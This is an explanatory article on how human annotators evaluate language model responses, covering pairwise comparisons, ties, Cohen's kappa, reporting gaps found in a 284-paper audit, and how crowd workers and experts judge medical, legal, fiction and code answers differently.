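# Human annotation protocols for evaluating language model responses: annotator qualifications, AI-use bans and reliability

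## What a human evaluation of model responses measures

Human evaluation of language models means having people judge the text the models write. Researchers and AI companies use it where no answer key exists, as with advice, summaries, stories and explanations. The people who judge are called annotators, and a written protocol sets who may judge, what the annotators see, which tools and how much time they have, and how the organisers combine the judgments into a result.

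An evaluation consists of items, such as a prompt with two responses from different models. One example appears in the annotator instructions for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of some 40,000 comparisons for training AI models. The prompt is "Who won the Euro 2024?" Response 1 correctly names Spain as the winner of the football tournament but wrongly puts the final in Munich on July 13. Response 2 wrongly names England but correctly puts the final in Berlin on July 14. The instructions tell annotators to rank Response 1 higher despite its two mistakes, because the user mainly wanted to know the winner.

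Suppose three annotators compare two models' responses to an item, and two prefer Response 1 while one prefers Response 2. The model that wrote Response 1 wins the item by majority vote. The organisers repeat this over several hundred items and calculate the share that each model wins. For *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), for example, 428 people on the paid-task platform Prolific compared pairs of interfaces that AI systems had built. Three people judged each pair, with ties allowed, and the majority vote decided the result.

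Human evaluations produce claims such as Anthropic's February 2026 statement that, in early testing, users of its coding tool preferred Claude Sonnet 4.6 to its predecessor roughly 70% of the time. The announcement did not include how many users judged, whether they knew which model they were using, or how undecided votes were handled. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found that research papers often omit such details too.

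The details of an evaluation matter because each step from individual votes to a final claim discards information. If model A wins each of 100 items by two votes to one, its win rate is 100%, even though a third of the votes went to model B. Split votes are common, even among experts. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, and all three agreed on only 57.8% of the pairs.

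### Comparisons, ratings and ties

The football item is a pairwise comparison, in which the annotator says which of two responses is better. With a rating scale, the annotator instead scores each response separately, often from 1 to 5. Both methods are common. In the papers that Mei and colleagues read, 22% used pairwise comparison, 22% used Likert scales (graded answers such as "disagree" to "agree"), 21% used numeric scales, and 26% used yes-or-no questions.

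Rating a response requires a standard for what counts as good, and that standard can change over time, whereas comparing two responses requires only the responses. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, measured this change on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and choose one answer, declare a tie, or vote "both are bad". A "both are bad" vote is in effect a rating, because it requires a view of what is acceptable. The study covers about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models whose versions never changed. In fourteen pairs of models that visitors judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time. But in 2024, when visitors cast most of the votes, the stronger model's share of the decisive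 votes showed no trend. Comparing ratings from 2023 with ratings from 2024 could therefore easily have made the models seem worse when the annotators had become stricter.

Comparisons avoid much of this problem, but the winner can still be a poor response, as Response 1 is. Some studies therefore collect both scores and comparisons. Annotators for *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) scored 100 responses from 1 to 5 on five qualities and separately compared 30 pairs. Wang and colleagues had annotators score each response, then choose the better one and rate the strength of their preference on three levels, from "slightly better" to "much better". Annotators could also indicate that neither response was valid.

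Wang and colleagues did not let annotators record a tie. Annotators who found two responses equal had to mark the shorter one as slightly better, so some of the "slightly better" votes in the dataset reflect this rule rather than a preference. Where a protocol does allow ties, the organisers must decide how to count them. If model A wins 45 items out of 100, model B wins 30, and 25 end in a tie, A's win rate can correctly be reported as 45% of all items, 60% of the items with a winner, or 57.5% if each tie counts as half a win.

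The meaning of a draw is also unclear. A draw often reflects an easy question that both models got right, but rating systems usually treat it as evidence that the models are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on three sets of Arena votes, in which 30 to 40% of the comparisons were draws. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, but their likelihood depended very little on how close the two models' ratings were. Leaving the ratings unchanged after a draw made them slightly better at predicting later votes.

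Annotators also disagree most often about whether two answers are tied. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), several annotators judged the same 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of their disagreements, one annotator called a tie and another picked a better answer, while in the rest they disagreed about which answer was better.

### Ranking models and checking LLM judges

One of the two main uses of human judgments in evaluation is to rank models directly. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) converts its votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, according to its *FAQ*. This method assigns each language model a strength r, and the probability that A beats B is 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). Equal strengths give A a 50% chance of winning, and a one-point lead gives it about 73%. The leaderboard shows the strengths that best fit all the votes.

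Researchers also use human evaluation to check an LLM judge, a language model that scores responses in place of a person. Human judgment is slow and expensive, so researchers let an LLM judge score thousands of responses and ask people to judge a small sample of them. If the verdicts match, the researchers trust the LLM judge's scores for the rest. Mei and colleagues found that the share of papers at EMNLP, a large conference on language technology, that used both people and LLM judges to assess the same qualities rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025.

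*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) reports a typical check of an LLM judge against human annotators. One native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese judged roughly 100 comparisons without seeing the LLM judge's verdicts. When neither called a tie, the annotator and the LLM judge chose the same response 88 to 93% of the time. This agreement is high, but with only one annotator per language, the check can't show which of them was wrong when they disagreed, or whether both were wrong when they agreed. Many checks also reduce the human judgments to a single label per item, which treats a two-to-one vote the same as a unanimous one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) lists more than a dozen earlier works that measured agreement this way.

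Errors in the human votes are more harmful when the votes are used to check an LLM judge than when they are used to produce a ranking. They distort only one result in a ranking, but in a check they can lead to the approval of an LLM judge that misses the same problems as the annotators and is then used to score everything else.

### Agreement without accuracy

Reliability is how consistent judgments are when the same annotator repeats them or another annotator makes them. Validity is how well the judgments measure what the researchers say they measure, and it can be low even when reliability is high.

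Reliability is the easier of the two to test because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 comparisons twice, three days apart, and chose the same side 68.0% of the time. They chose the same response again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better", which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

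A variation on the football item shows how validity differs from reliability. Both responses now name Spain, but Response 1 confidently gives the wrong date for the final, July 13, while Response 2 says mid-July and admits to being unsure of the day. Three annotators all prefer Response 1 because it seems more complete, and none of them looks up the date. Three more annotators with the same habits would probably vote the same way. These votes are good evidence that people prefer Response 1 on a quick reading, but they are wrong as judgments of accuracy. Validity therefore depends on the claim as well as the votes, and a study that collects preferences but reports "quality" has changed the claim.

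In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of AI answers took dense text and long lists of references as signs of quality over three rounds, whether or not the references were credible or relevant, and they overlooked factual errors in the dense passages. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes an older project at UCLA that sorted television programmes into categories of violence and worked hard to make its annotators agree. They did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept.

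Low agreement among annotators does not prove that a study is invalid. Kraus and Kroll distinguish disagreement caused by inattention or unclear instructions, which organisers should remove, from disagreement caused by differences in belief and taste, which is part of what a preference study is meant to measure. The experts who compared research reports agreed more about law and regulation than about the arts, as one would expect of competent judges.

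### Four threats and the rules against them

Each of four protocol rules guards against a different way for a vote to lose its meaning.

An annotator may lack the knowledge to spot an error. The false date in the football item takes a minute to look up, but someone without training can miss a flaw in a proof or a drug dosage. Qualification rules are meant to reduce this risk. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science and mathematics items, work experience in software engineering for code items, and fluency for items in other languages.

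An annotator may also paste both responses into a chatbot and copy its verdict, in which case the vote records a language model's opinion instead of the annotator's. A study meant to check an LLM judge would then be comparing one language model with another. An AI-use ban forbids this but need not forbid all help. Wang and colleagues prohibited LLM tools but encouraged their annotators to check facts with a search engine.

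Some annotators do not read the responses, or read them after hours of similar work. Kraus and Kroll warn that long and complex tasks lead to errors from fatigue, and recommend short tasks or dividing the work into small portions. Time rules can set a minimum time per item, a limit on each session, or a completion window, which is the number of days or weeks an annotator has to finish all the judgments.

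Finally, the annotator may want one system to win. A researcher who has spent a year building a model may favour it without meaning to, so some protocols exclude the study's authors from judging.

Blinding offers partial protection against the same threat. The organisers hide which system produced each response so that annotators cannot favour a system by name. Arena reveals the names only after the vote, and votes cast after that do not count towards the ranking. The creative-writing study also showed the two responses in random order and hid the automated scores and the other annotators' judgments. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), an experiment with fallacious arguments, supports hiding the source. It found that labels stating the source of a comment biased people's judgments more than those of language models. But blinding works only if annotators cannot guess which system wrote a response,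 and people who built a system may recognise its style. Blinding also does not help when annotators lack the knowledge, time or motivation to judge the responses.

Agreement between annotators is a poor way to detect most of these threats. Annotators who all lack the training to see an error will all miss it. Those who consult the same chatbot will probably agree more than those who think for themselves, and annotators who built the system together may share a bias. Only careless voting tends to lower agreement, and even then not if everyone takes the same shortcut, such as choosing the longer response.

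### Observed agreement and Cohen's kappa

Studies nonetheless offer agreement more readily than any other figure as proof of quality. Observed agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. If they match on 80 of 100 items, observed agreement is 80%.

That figure flatters them, because two people who never read the responses would also match on some items. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two annotators, removes the matches that luck would produce:

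kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each annotator chooses each answer. Suppose two annotators each choose Response 1 on half of the items and Response 2 on the other half. By chance, they would both choose Response 1 on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the items and both choose Response 2 on another 25%, so they would agree on 50%. If the observed agreement is 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6, meaning their agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect. A kappa of 1 means they always agree, 0 means they agree as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they agree less often than that.

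Kappa also depends on how many answers annotators can choose from. If the protocol adds a tie button and both annotators use the three answers equally often, chance agreement drops to about 33%, and 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.7. When one answer is much more common than the others, kappa can be low even if agreement is high. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators agreed on 99.5% of 200 judgments and had a kappa of 0. Coefficients such as Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the correction for chance agreement to more than two annotators.

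Kappa between human annotators can also serve as the standard for an LLM judge. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), the average kappa between human annotators was 0.801, and an LLM judge counted as human-like if its own average kappa was within one standard deviation of that figure. Careless human annotation makes this kind of test easier to pass, because it lowers the average the judge has to match and probably widens the standard deviation.

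A high kappa may also be partly due to the votes and items that researchers removed before calculating it. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89, weighted to penalise large differences more than small ones. They collected three to five votes per item, kept the three closest together, and dropped the items on which even those three were far apart. The 0.89 measures agreement among only the remaining votes, and three new annotators would probably agree less on a fresh item.

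## What 284 published evaluations reported about their annotators

Wang and colleagues disclosed which votes they dropped, so readers can discount their kappa of 0.89. Most papers disclose much less. The best evidence is Mei and colleagues' audit of human evaluations of long AI-written texts, such as summaries, stories and dialogue.

The audit began with 9,172 papers from five conferences on language technology, published from 2023 to 2025. A keyword search cut these to 8,408. Three language models then voted on whether each paper studied long texts and whether people had judged the output, and 1,891 papers met both criteria. The researchers read a sample of 356 of them, all from 2024 and 2025, and found that 72 did not qualify, which left 284 to code in full. If the models were wrong equally often about the rest, only about 1,500 of the 1,891 papers qualify. The researchers also found human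 evaluation in three of 50 papers that the models had rejected for lacking it.

The coders answered 37 questions about the first human evaluation in each paper. Twenty of these are the audit's reporting criteria, each covering one detail that a paper could report. Four criteria are about the task, including the qualities judged and the instructions to annotators. Nine are about how votes were collected, including the number of annotators, their recruitment and their pay, and seven are about the analysis. The coding was lenient, and a paper earned credit for any information on a criterion. A paper that said only that three students had rated 100 summaries would probably get credit for the number of annotators, the number of items and the annotators' background.

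Even under this rule, the median paper met 7 of the 20 criteria. Five papers met more than 13, and none met all 20. Not every criterion applies to every study, since a study whose annotators settle their differences by discussion may have no agreement figure to report. But Mei and colleagues expected most studies to meet 15 or 16.

### What readers cannot judge

The table gives the share of papers that reported each main detail and what a reader loses when a paper omits it.

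| Detail | Papers reporting it | What a reader cannot judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 85% | How far chance could have moved the result |
| Number of annotators | 77% | Whether the result reflects one or two people's taste |
| Any background on the annotators | 71% | Whether they could spot errors in the subject |
| Instructions to annotators | 52% | Which question the votes answer |
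| Agreement between annotators | 46% | Whether other annotators would vote the same way |
| Recruitment platform | 35% | Which population the annotators came from |
| Method of resolving disagreements | 30% | How individual votes became a result |
| Payment | 29% | Whether annotators had a reason to hurry |
| Image or code of the voting interface | 28% | What annotators saw, including any system names |
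| Number of items behind the agreement figure | 17% | How much weight the agreement figure can bear |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 9% | Whether the gap between two models exceeds chance |
| Removal of bad votes | 6% | Whether the researchers dropped votes, and which ones |
| Power analysis | 0% | Whether the study was large enough for its purpose |

Some studies have only one annotator and so no agreement to report. Among papers with more than one, 51% gave an agreement figure.

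The gaps in statistical reporting matter because the studies are small. The median number of annotators was three, and the median number of items was 170. If model A wins 55% of 170 comparisons, with no ties, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47.5% to 62.5%, so model B could still be better. Readers need the number of items to calculate this interval, but 15% of the papers don't report that number.

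The sample sizes in the audit ranged from 10 to 23,040, and no paper had used a power analysis to choose its sample size. A power analysis calculates, before a study begins, how many items are needed to detect a difference of a given size. For example, a study needs about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55% at the usual 5% significance level. With 170 comparisons, the chance is about 25%.

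The method of resolving disagreements between annotators can change the result. Suppose three annotators score a response 5, 5 and 1. A majority vote gives 5 and an average gives 3.7. A discussion might end at 1 if the third annotator noticed an error that the others missed. About 70% of the papers didn't name a method. Among those that did, 38% used majority vote, 24% averaged the scores and 17% sought a consensus.

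Of the details that papers leave out, the annotators' instructions matter most for validity. In the football item from the previous section, choosing the more accurate response is a different task from choosing the one the annotator likes more. In almost half of the papers, readers must guess which kind of task the annotators had from a word such as "quality" or "relevance".

### Who the annotators were

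Of the papers that gave some background on their annotators, 50% used experts, 31% used students and 13% used their own authors. These groups can overlap, because a doctoral student may also be an author and an expert.

The audit counted annotators as experts "as described by authors", so a paper could call its annotators experts without naming a degree, a job or even a subject. Among the papers that gave any background information, education was the most common detail, but only 48% included it. Only 14% of all papers stated who was allowed to take part. Readers can therefore seldom tell whether an "expert" is a practising doctor or a computer scientist who has read about medicine.

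The 13% figure for authors probably underestimates how often authors serve as annotators across the field, because papers that give no background may also have used their authors. Researchers disagree about whether authors should judge at all, but readers can allow for possible bias only if the paper discloses that its authors were annotators.

The audit did not cover AI use, time limits or blinding, so it provides no estimate of how many studies forbade chatbots or hid the names of the systems. *HumanVQA* (2026) provides some indirect evidence on time limits. It includes a review of 101 reports on tests for models that interpret images. Forty-nine of the reports gave a human baseline, the score people achieve on the same test, and only one stated a time limit. The people in these studies mostly answered questions rather than comparing responses, but time affects their results in much the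 same way.

### Human votes as a check on LLM judges

Half of the 284 papers also used an LLM judge, and a fifth of those used it to score qualities that the human annotators did not judge. Across the larger set of papers, the audit found that people judged the output in 61% of papers on long texts in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. The number of papers with human evaluation almost doubled between 2023 and 2025, from 446 to 872, but research on long texts grew even faster. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), who extracted data automatically from 14,171 papers, also found a rapid shift towards LLM judges in research on dialogue.

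Papers now use human votes to validate an LLM judge more often than they did in 2023, but the EMNLP shares in the previous section are rough estimates. A language model labelled the papers, and on this question it agreed with the human coders on only 76% of a test set. Labelling errors may therefore explain some of the rise in 2024 and the fall in 2025.

Mei and colleagues found no obvious improvement in reporting among the papers that used human votes to validate an LLM judge. Readers of such a paper must trust the judge because it agrees with people, but they often know little about who those people were or how they voted.

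### One audit, two agreement figures

The audit gives two different figures for agreement among its coders. Two lead authors and three students coded the papers. At the end of training, the students each coded the same five papers, and the researchers compared each student's answers with the lead authors' consensus answers.

In the June 2026 version of the paper, the methods section gives 81% agreement and a kappa of 0.51 for the yes-or-no questions. The recommendations section includes a sample paragraph that shows other researchers how to report such details briefly, but it gives 73% and 0.54 for the same questions.

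The version that Mei and colleagues submitted for review in January 2026 offers a likely explanation. Its methods section gives 81% agreement on 115 yes-or-no answers, 59% on 30 answers chosen from a list, and 30% on 10 answers that allowed several choices. The average over all 155 answers is:

(115 × 81% + 30 × 59% + 10 × 30%) / 155 ≈ 73%

The 73% is therefore probably the January figure for all questions, mislabelled as the figure for yes-or-no questions. The kappa of 0.54 is the January figure for yes-or-no questions alone. By June the researchers had revised the kappas and the other two percentages in the methods section, but the sample paragraph still had the old numbers.

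The 73% agreement and the kappa of 0.54 also appear inconsistent under the formula for kappa. On yes-or-no questions, chance agreement is at least 50% unless one annotator mostly answers yes and the other mostly answers no. With 73% observed agreement, kappa could then be at most (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46.

The discrepancy hardly affects the audit's main findings, but it shows why an agreement figure must be reported with details of the data behind it. Here, those details are the type of question, the five papers, and that each student was compared with the lead authors rather than with the other students. Readers also need to know that the figure comes from a short test before the main coding. After training, each coder received a separate batch of papers, and a lead author checked 105 of the papers that others had coded, so most of the audit's results depend on one person's reading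 of each paper.

Verbal labels cannot replace these details. The sample paragraph calls kappas of 0.25 to 0.3 "moderate", but they would be "fair" on the scale the audit itself uses for other papers' results.

### What reporting standards ask for

Several groups have written standards that would fill many of these gaps. The most detailed for language research is the Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS), a long form on which researchers record how they ran an evaluation. Belz and Thomson (2025) revised the form in *HEDS 3.0* after using it in many attempts to repeat earlier studies.

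HEDS covers three of the four protocol rules:

- **Qualifications:** researchers state whether the annotators are experts in the subject, such as nurses who judge reports from an intensive care unit.
- **Time:** they state whether annotators must finish each judgment, or the whole evaluation, within a set time or in one sitting.
- **Stake in the outcome:** they state whether anyone running the study was also an annotator, and whether they already knew any of the annotators.

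The form has no question about AI tools. Researchers could mention a ban under training or quality checks, but if they don't, readers can't tell from the form whether annotators used a chatbot.

Belz and Thomson recommend completing the form before the experiment, as part of a public record of the design. That would make it harder for researchers to change the rules after seeing the votes. The form also covers power analysis, payment and the exact wording that annotators see. They acknowledge that it takes considerable time and effort, especially the first time, but argue that the gain in rigour is worth it.

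*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for AI companies' reports on whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Most items have a minimum requirement for partial credit and a stricter one for full credit. When people grade a model's answers, the minimum includes reporting the graders' qualifications, any institutional affiliation, and whether the grading was blind. Full credit also requires the number of graders and how the company recruited them. Affiliations can reveal some stakes in the outcome, such as a grader working for the developer. The grading items do not require a time limit or a statement about AI use, although a sample passage in the standard reports that graders spent an average of eight minutes per question.

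STREAM has separate items for human baselines. Under these items, companies should describe who took the test, how they were recruited, and how their performance was elicited. A full answer would include the time allowed and whether participants could use search engines or AI tools.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, wrote a checklist for human baselines and used it to review 115 of them. They concluded that existing baselines are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to compare people with AI reliably. The four protocol rules also affect these comparisons. A model can seem "superhuman" because the people it beat had no training in the subject or only a few minutes per question. If those people used a chatbot, the comparison is partly between two AI systems.

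None of this guarantees a meaningful agreement figure. In HEDS, researchers enter how they measured agreement and the score. In STREAM, a company can earn partial credit just by stating that agreement was high, and full credit by giving a suitable statistic. Neither standard's agreement items require reporting how many judgments the statistic is based on. Mei and colleagues include this number among their 20 criteria, and it is one of the details papers most often omit.

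### Who checks the checklists

Standards also depend on researchers completing them honestly and carefully. Mei and colleagues object that authors fill in checklists themselves, nobody outside the study validates the answers, and reviewers rarely check their accuracy. The online HEDS form flags blank fields and invalid combinations of answers, but it cannot detect when researchers wrongly describe an annotator as an expert.

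An outside audit is one remedy. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three AI companies' spring 2025 reports with STREAM. For most evaluations, two analysts worked independently, and then all three authors met to settle differences. They also sent their findings to the companies, which could object before publication.

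Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and seven were met by none. Individual evaluations did worse. The best-documented evaluation in OpenAI's o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, and the best in Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report met 5 of 19. The companies published these reports before STREAM existed, so the gaps do not show that they ignored the standard. But Reed and colleagues chose reports that were unusually detailed for their time, so other companies' reports would probably have scored lower. The three auditors were independent of the companies, but all three had helped write the standard.

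The audit also showed that without a human baseline, readers cannot tell how a model compares with people. For example, Google DeepMind's report showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had improved, but compared it only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts on the same six tests. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of them and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The virology comparison is flawed, however, because the experts had answered a harder version of the questions, which readers can learn only from good documentation.

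## Crowd workers and experts judging the same responses

Requiring annotators to have certain qualifications improves an evaluation only if people with different backgrounds would judge the same responses differently. Researchers can test this by giving the same responses to experts and lay people, or by comparing annotators' judgments with an independent check.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) took the second approach. They studied crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online, usually without any check of their professional background. The models dated from 2023 and were far weaker than today's, but the experiment shows how a response's tone can hide its errors.

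### Confident tone and missed errors

In the first part of the study, crowd workers checked 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten types of error. Other crowd workers scored the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors, and errors that misrepresented information in the prompt, lowered it much less.

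Inattention does not explain this result, because when Hosking and colleagues mixed in some responses written for a different prompt, annotators scored these below the proper response more than 97% of the time. But annotators also marked the misplaced responses as less factual, although answering the wrong question does not make a statement false. Their overall impression of each response probably influenced their answers about specific errors.

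In the second part, the researchers changed the tone of the responses with an instruction hidden from annotators. In four separate versions, they told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to be cautious and uncertain, to use complex technical language, or to use very simple language. Crowd workers marked the errors in these responses, and the three authors checked 300 examples of each error type themselves to provide an expert standard.

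Crowd workers reported fewer factual errors and fewer misrepresentations of the prompt than the authors did. The gap was 5 to 8 percentage points in cautious responses, 11 to 16 points in ordinary ones and 17 to 22 points in assertive ones. Crowd workers reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, while the authors found fewer, probably because the cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims.

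Complex language had a different effect. The authors found fewer factual errors in complex responses, but the crowd workers' error rate hardly changed.

However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of expertise. The authors designed it and labeled the responses themselves, and they acknowledge that their labels were not strictly unbiased. They also annotated carefully, while a paid crowd worker has little reason to look up every claim. Checking summaries and how-to guides rarely requires professional training, so much of the gap may come from effort rather than knowledge.

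### Medicine and law

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten lay people judged the same 90 medical answers. ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had each answered 30 questions from the online forum r/AskDocs. Neither group knew which model had written each answer.

The physicians scored the three models clearly differently. They rated ChatGPT highest on accuracy, completeness and conveying the right degree of urgency, and judged its answers to have the lowest potential for harm. The lay people rated all three models favourably, with little difference between them, so a study that used only lay people would have missed the differences the physicians found.

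But the two groups also answered different questions. Physicians scored qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, while lay people scored trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the advice. Three models can be equally easy to understand and still differ in accuracy. Both groups would have to answer at least one identical question to measure the effect of medical training alone.

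Lay people found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. With Gemini, lay people placed more trust in the answers that physicians rated as more accurate.

Patients can also be critical judges. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, a patient panel rated replies to messages from people with cancer. On general educational questions, the panel trusted the chatbot's replies about as much as the physicians' replies. On messages about medical decisions, the panel rated the chatbot's replies not trustworthy or only slightly trustworthy 49% of the time, compared with 7% for the physicians' replies.

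In law, experts and lay people seem to have similar preferences. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, recruited 16 professors of contract law, who wrote questions that students typically ask and then answered some of them. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions. In 2,918 blinded comparisons of which answer they would rather give a student, the professors chose the AI answer over a colleague's about 75% of the time. Every professor preferred the AI answers overall. The professors flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful to learning, against 12.1% of their colleagues' answers.

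*Objection Overruled!* (2024) found a similar leaning among lay people, who were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than on advice from lawyers when they did not know the source. The two studies used different questions and measured different things, so their results cannot show how often professors and the public agree.

Salinas and colleagues also tested whether more skilled professors were less likely to choose the AI answer, measuring each professor's skill by how often colleagues preferred that professor's own answers. The more skilled professors were not noticeably less likely to do so, although 16 people are too few to rule out a modest difference. The professors chose longer answers more often, which could mean that experts also respond to surface features or that the longer answers were better. Length and style together explained only part of the AI systems'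 advantage.

### Fiction and code

Experts and crowd workers disagree most clearly about fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 readers trained in Master of Fine Arts (MFA) writing programmes and 516 college-educated readers from Prolific judged pairs of short passages, each imitating a well-known author. In each pair, an MFA-trained writer wrote one passage and an AI model wrote the other.

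The AI passages came from two methods. In one, the models received the same instructions as the human writers. In the other, the researchers first fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the author's complete works. The table gives the approximate share of comparisons the AI passage won.

| Readers | Quality, instructions only | Quality, fine-tuned | Style, instructions only | Style, fine-tuned |
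|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | 26% | 58% | 29% | 74% |
| College-educated | 57% | 70% | 51% | 80% |

The paper reports the percentages for fine-tuned AI, and the others are calculated from its odds ratios, which look more extreme than the underlying votes. When MFA-trained readers judged the quality of passages from AI without fine-tuning, the odds ratio was 0.13. This ratio divides the AI passage's odds of winning by the human passage's odds, so it is the square of the AI passage's odds. Its square root is about 0.36, and odds of 0.36 to 1 correspond to a win rate of 0.36 / 1.36, or about 26%.

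Without fine-tuning, the two groups disagreed about whether the human or AI passages were better written. With fine-tuning, both preferred the AI passages, the college-educated readers by a wider margin. The MFA-trained readers also agreed with one another more. In the comparisons without fine-tuning, their kappa for quality was 0.41, against 0.08 for the larger group of college-educated readers. The larger group's low agreement does not necessarily mean its members were careless, since their preference for the AI passages was still too consistent to be chance.

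The MFA-trained readers may not have been neutral, because they had also written the human passages, although none of them judged their own work. Blinding may have failed too, because an AI detector identified 97% of the AI passages written from instructions alone but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. MFA-trained readers were much less likely to choose passages that the detector rated as AI-written, but this tendency was much weaker among the other readers. The trained readers may have disliked the clichés in these passages, or they may have recognised AI writing and voted against it. The density of clichés explained about 16% of the link between detection and preference, so both explanations remain possible.

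There is less evidence about code. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human answers 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. This suggests that people don't always prefer the correct answer to a programming question, but these figures do not show whether experienced programmers judge better than beginners.

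### When a crowd can replace an expert

When a judgment needs little specialist knowledge, the majority vote of crowd workers can come close to an expert's verdict. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports an example from hate-speech labelling rather than the evaluation of model responses. Crowd workers decided whether TikTok content was anti-immigrant, and an expert then relabelled 120 items without seeing their votes. The expert agreed with the crowd majority on 88% of items (kappa 0.73). Agreement was 96% where the crowd was unanimous and 72% where it split.

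This pattern suggests a cheaper protocol in which experts judge only the items on which crowd workers disagree. It would work poorly for items that require specialist knowledge, where crowd workers can all agree and still be wrong. Crowd workers also do not always match trained coders, even with written rules. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowd workers who applied a codebook to texts agreed with human coders less than language models did.

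### When experts disagree

Experts can also disagree, and how much they agree can depend on what the protocol asks them to judge. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians to judge 300 answers to 100 real patient questions. Each question had one answer from a physician and two from language models. Three physicians judged each answer for correctness, relevance and whether it communicated risks. They graded some answers as a whole and others sentence by sentence, with up to six sentences per answer.

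The better method depended on the quality being judged:

- **Correctness:** kappa was 0.74 for whole answers and about 0.9 for sentences.
- **Relevance:** kappa was 0.71 for whole answers and about 0.3 for sentences.
- **Communicating risks:** kappa was 0.24 for whole answers and either 0.43 or 0.27 for sentences, depending on how the researchers combined the grades.

A physician can often check a medical claim from one sentence. But relevance depends on how the sentences relate to each other, and noticing a missing warning requires reading the whole answer. Bologna and colleagues therefore recommend judging correctness for each sentence and relevance for the whole answer.

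Their figures use Randolph's kappa, which calculates chance agreement as if annotators used every available grade equally often. It gives higher values than Cohen's kappa when one grade is much more common than the others. If most sentences were correct, the high agreement on correctness may partly result from the choice of statistic.

Judging each sentence separately also took longer, about 460 seconds per answer compared with 240 for judging the answer as a whole. Judging only three sentences halved the work and produced ratings that correlated above 0.8 with ratings based on six sentences.

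All six physicians had cared for patients, but the questions were about general primary care and the physicians' specialties included pathology, radiology and surgery. A medical degree is therefore a looser qualification than experience in the exact work being evaluated. GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, requires its graders to have that experience.

Experts can also agree on which response is better but agree much less on whether a response contains factual errors. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, asked three physicians with 1, 4 and 23 years of experience to compare two replies to each of 70 real questions about drug treatment, one written by physicians and the other by ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.943 for which reply was better but only 0.486 for whether a reply contained a factual error.

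The physicians probably agreed almost perfectly on preference because the old model was so weak. The least experienced physician gave the human replies a median score of 5 out of 5 for quality of information and ChatGPT's replies a median of 2. When two responses are closer in quality, the choice may depend on the same errors these physicians disagreed about. The study cannot show how experience affects judgment because it had only one physician at each level of experience.

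### Which people an LLM judge agrees with

The annotators' background also affects whether an LLM judge appears to work. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 language models as judges on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection they created of 20 datasets with human judgments of text. In the paper's 2025 version, agreement varied widely between tasks. GPT-4o's agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.84 on one test of instruction following and 0.01 on medical safety.

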